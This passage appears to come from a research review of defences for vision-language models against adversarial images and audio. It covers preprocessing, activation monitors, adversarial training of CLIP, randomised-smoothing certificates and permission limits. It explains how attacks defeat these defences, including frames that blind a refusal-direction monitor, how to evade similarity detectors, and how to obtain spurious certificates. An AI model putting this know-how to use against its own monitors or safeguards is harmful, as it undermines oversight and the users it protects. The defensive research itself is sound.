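average over T of Σ L(M(T(x), c), B(c)), summed over all contexts c in C

Suppose image A has a loss of 0.1 unaltered and 5 after compression, while image B has a loss of 0.5 either way. An ordinary search, which measures loss only on the unaltered image, selects A. If the defender compresses half of all images, the average loss is 2.55 for A and 0.5 for B, so a search using the new objective selects B. Bailey's moving patches were optimised by minimising a similar average, taken over positions.

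A defence can also stop a search from finding adversarial images by making the gradients useless, even though such images still exist. Bailey and colleagues cite earlier research that found this problem, called obfuscated gradients, in many defences that had no proof of robustness. New attacks then broke those defences under the same limits as the original tests.

Malik and Naseer show that how well a defence appears to work can depend on the strength of the attack. Earlier work had reported that changes to the written prompt, such as a warning that the image might be manipulated, made models more robust. When Malik and Naseer repeated the test with a stronger attack, the same changes barely helped an ordinary LLaVA. Random noise was more effective, raising LLaVA's scores from near zero to roughly those of specially trained models, even when the attack averaged its loss over noisy copies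 of the image. However, they acknowledge that noise does not protect against an attacker who has full access and adapts completely to the defence.

### What removing a steering frame costs

Bissenali and colleagues tested how much altering the input as a defence reduces a model's ordinary performance, using the picture frames that imitate a steered model's activations. Their main test used frames that make Qwen2.5-VL-7B comply with harmful requests, scored on StrongREJECT. For a frame trained in the ordinary way, blurring the picture by half a pixel lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.16, and the model still answered 70% of ordinary questions about pictures correctly.

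They then trained a second frame using expectation over transformations, covering compression, noise and blur. The table shows what is needed to remove the second frame's effect. The score without any attack is 0.07.

| Alteration to every picture | Score with the robust frame | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 70% |
| Blur of 1.5 pixels | About 0.07 | 64% |
| JPEG at quality 10 | About 0.07 | 60% |
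| Shrinking to half size and enlarging again | 0.15 | 66% |
| Slight random crop | 0.09–0.15 | 68% |
| Slight shrinking and random placement on a grey canvas | 0.09–0.15 | 69% |

Blur and compression reduce accuracy, as the researchers say all simple preprocessing does, but the last two rows, which come from their appendix, show a much better trade-off between protection and accuracy. The accuracy figures are based on 265 questions, so the crop's apparent two-point drop is about five questions and could be chance.

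Cropping works because the frame is exactly as wide as one of the squares into which the model divides a picture. Moving the whole picture by as little as two pixels misaligns the frame with these squares and removes its effect, even though no pixel value has changed. The search had not included such shifts, and the researchers describe adding them as a natural next step. Cropping has therefore been tested only against a frame that was not optimised to withstand it, as blur was with the first frame. A frame that tolerated shifts might need to be larger, as Bailey's moving patches did.

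For sound, compressing a recording heavily enough to suppress a robust clip lowered accuracy on questions about audio by 3.3%. Adding enough noise lowered it by 9.2%, and removing the higher frequencies lowered it by 6.4%. Compression caused the smallest loss of accuracy for sound but the largest for pictures, so a defender has to measure the loss separately for each type of input.

### Detecting unusual inputs

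A defender can also try to detect adversarial images rather than modify them. Flipping or blurring a normal image should change its representation in the image encoder only a little, but may disrupt an adversarial pattern and change the representation more. Zhang and colleagues compared each image's representation with those of several altered copies. The average cosine similarity was 0.86 for normal images and 0.61 for adversarial ones on MiniGPT-4, and 0.50 and 0.31 on InstructBLIP. On LLaVA it was 0.45 and 0.40, and the two groups overlapped so much that the method may be useless there. The researchers didn't test images optimised to keep this similarity high, which an attacker could attempt by adding a term to the loss.

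Someone who runs the model can also monitor its internal activations. Bissenali and colleagues measured them along the direction that each frame had been trained to imitate, and raised an alarm when they left their normal range. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, the alarm caught 91% to 100% of prompts with a trained frame. Frames of random noise triggered it at most 7% of the time, so the alarm responds to the steering rather than to unusual pixels. Holding the activations along that direction at their usual level undid most of a frame's effect and left accuracy almost unchanged on pictures without a trained frame.

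Both methods require the defender to know which direction to monitor. Alarms set on other personas' directions often went off too, because the directions overlap, but an alarm set on a random direction was much weaker. The refusal direction normally separates harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99 where 0.5 is chance, but the score fell to 0.55 when the compliance frame was present. A monitor that uses this direction to detect harmful requests would therefore miss them when the attack is working.

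Filters such as Llama Guard check a model's inputs and outputs for unsafe content. A reply in French or a favourable account of a share price contains nothing unsafe, so these filters are not designed to block it.

### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training changes the model itself. At each step, a search finds the alteration δ that does the most damage within the budget, and the training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce that damage:

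min over θ of the average over x of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ) ], with no pixel value changed by more than ε

Most of this work concerns CLIP, the image encoder in LLaVA and many similar models, because a developer can retrain the encoder once and put it back into the larger model. The FARE method trains the encoder to represent an attacked picture much as the original encoder represented the clean one. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) adds a second aim, to move the attacked picture's representation closer to that of its own caption and further from that of the most similar wrong caption.

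The researchers tested the retrained encoder on 11 image-classification datasets with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. The original CLIP classified no images correctly at a budget of 2/255. The retrained version classified 38.9% correctly at 2/255 and 23.0% at 4/255, and FARE came within two points of both figures. But retraining reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 76.4% to 57.4%, and on satellite images from 63.1% to 16.3%. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) calls such losses the accuracy-robustness trade-off, and Zhang's group suggests they may be one reason developers have mostly ignored adversarial training.

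When used in LLaVA, the encoder lowered average accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures from 55.3% to 47.5%. The largest drop was on questions that require reading text in the picture, where accuracy fell from 45.3% to 25.2%. That would be a serious problem for an agent that works from screenshots, because it has to read the text in them.

Malik and Naseer argue that keeping the new encoder compatible with the old one limits how robust it can become. They instead took encoders that other researchers had trained from the start on adversarially altered web images and their captions, then trained LLaVA to use them. Their strongest attack changed pixel values by up to 8/255, ran for 100 steps per search, and tried pushing the model away from several correct answers in turn. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions.

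| Image encoder and training | Captions, ordinary | Captions, attacked | Questions, ordinary | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| CLIP retrained with FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Encoder trained on attacked web data | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with LLaVA also trained on attacks | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Ordinary CLIP, with LLaVA trained on attacks | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5% | 0% |

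The better encoder is more robust than FARE and also loses less ordinary performance, so the trade-off between the two is not fixed. However, its original training takes a great deal of computation. The last row shows that adversarial training of the whole model fails when the encoder is fragile. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) also found that retraining a smaller CLIP on attacked web pictures with their real captions worked better than using category labels. Retraining with captions gave 35.1% accuracy under attack at the very small budget of 1/255, and 56.1% on unaltered pictures.

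Scores under attack depend heavily on which attack is used. With a simpler search at the same perturbation limit of 8/255, FARE's caption score was 39.0 instead of 13.0. Even the best model in the table loses more than a third of its accuracy on questions.

These attacks are designed only to make answers worse. Malik and Naseer also ran a test closer to reproducing a specified behaviour, using a 10,000-step search to try to force a chosen caption on each of 25 pictures. It succeeded almost every time against ordinary CLIP. FARE resisted to some extent at 4/255 but mostly failed at 8/255, while the encoders trained on web data suppressed the attack at both budgets. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) reports the same contrast, with 100% success against ordinary CLIP and none against large-scale robust encoders. This is encouraging because the attacks needed an image that works for only one question, which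 is easier to find than one that works for thousands. But the tests cover only small changes spread over a picture. The steering frames used 32/255, and a patch can use any pixel values.

Text inputs need their own defences. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) adversarially trains CLIP's text encoder, but it trains the image and text encoders separately and does not test attacks that optimise the image and text together.

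### What a certificate guarantees

All the results so far come from attacks that somebody tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that no alteration below a certain size can change the output, whatever search an attacker uses. The most practical method is randomised smoothing, which makes many noisy copies of an image, runs the model on each and takes the majority result. If noise with standard deviation σ gives the majority result with probability p, that result cannot change for any alteration smaller than

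R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of an alteration here is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The proof works because a small shift in the image hardly changes the cloud of noisy copies around it.

Randomised smoothing needs a fixed set of possible outputs, but a language model can write almost anything. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a second model to sort the replies into classes, which can be harmful and harmless, the commands a robot accepts, or groups of answers with the same meaning. They certified LLaVA 1.6 on harmful requests with σ = 0.5. Processing 100 noisy copies of an input took 2.8 seconds on four A100 processors, and processing 1,000 took 38 seconds.

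The number of copies limits the guarantee. Even if all n replies are harmless, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). For a 224 by 224 pixel image with values from 0 to 1, the largest possible certificates are as follows.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p | Largest R | Equivalent change to every pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 | 0.5/255 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 | 0.8/255 |
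| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 | 1.1/255 |

Most of the attacks on LLaVA used perturbations of at least 4/255, so these certificates would not cover them. More noise would increase R, but σ = 0.5 already obscures much of a picture. The experiment measured whether the model stayed harmless, and a model can refuse a harmful request without using the picture.

A certificate of this kind also doesn't cover patches. A radius of 1.60 is enough to move two of the picture's 150,528 values from 0 to 1, while a patch covering 7% of the picture can change more than 10,000 values by large amounts. A guarantee for changes of up to, say, 8/255 in each pixel value doesn't cover patches either, because a patch exceeds that limit wherever it differs strongly from the original picture. A patch outside the region covered by the proof may still fail.

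An adversarial image made without pixel limits has no original nearby for the defence to recover. The defended system makes noisy copies of whatever image it receives, and if most of them still produce the attacker's output, it certifies that output as stable. This could happen with inputs such as Bailey's moving patches, which still work under a lot of noise.

Each certificate also holds for only one image and one text, so a new question needs a new calculation. The certificate also depends on the model that classifies the replies as harmful or harmless. Seferis and colleagues prove that the radius stays valid if that model is wrong less than half the time, but the proof assumes that it errs equally often in both directions. If the model instead classifies every harmless reply correctly but accepts 40% of harmful ones, and only half of the replies are actually harmless, it will classify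 70% as harmless and the system will issue an unjustified certificate. Models that judge harmful replies do make lopsided errors of this kind.

### Limiting what the assistant may do

The remaining defence limits the damage if an attacker gains control of the model's output. Bailey and colleagues were worried about assistants that read untrusted material, hold private data and act for the user. Removing any one of the three reduces the damage. For example, an assistant that has just read a stranger's web page could be blocked from sending email until the user confirms the recipient and the contents. A separate model without access to the user's files could describe untrusted pictures, although its description would also be untrusted. Ordinary software can enforce such rules outside the model, so they work equally well against small pixel changes, patches, sounds and text. Some attacks on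 computer-use agents failed when the software interpreted or executed the command, but mostly because of clumsiness that better agents will correct.

Restrictions make an assistant less useful, and users who see many requests for confirmation may approve them without reading. Restrictions also don't prevent replies that are harmful in themselves, such as a slanted summary or a link to a fraudulent website. Bailey's group did not test any restrictions, but a tester can do so without an adversarial image by writing the attacker's command directly into the model's output and seeing whether the surrounding software carries it out.
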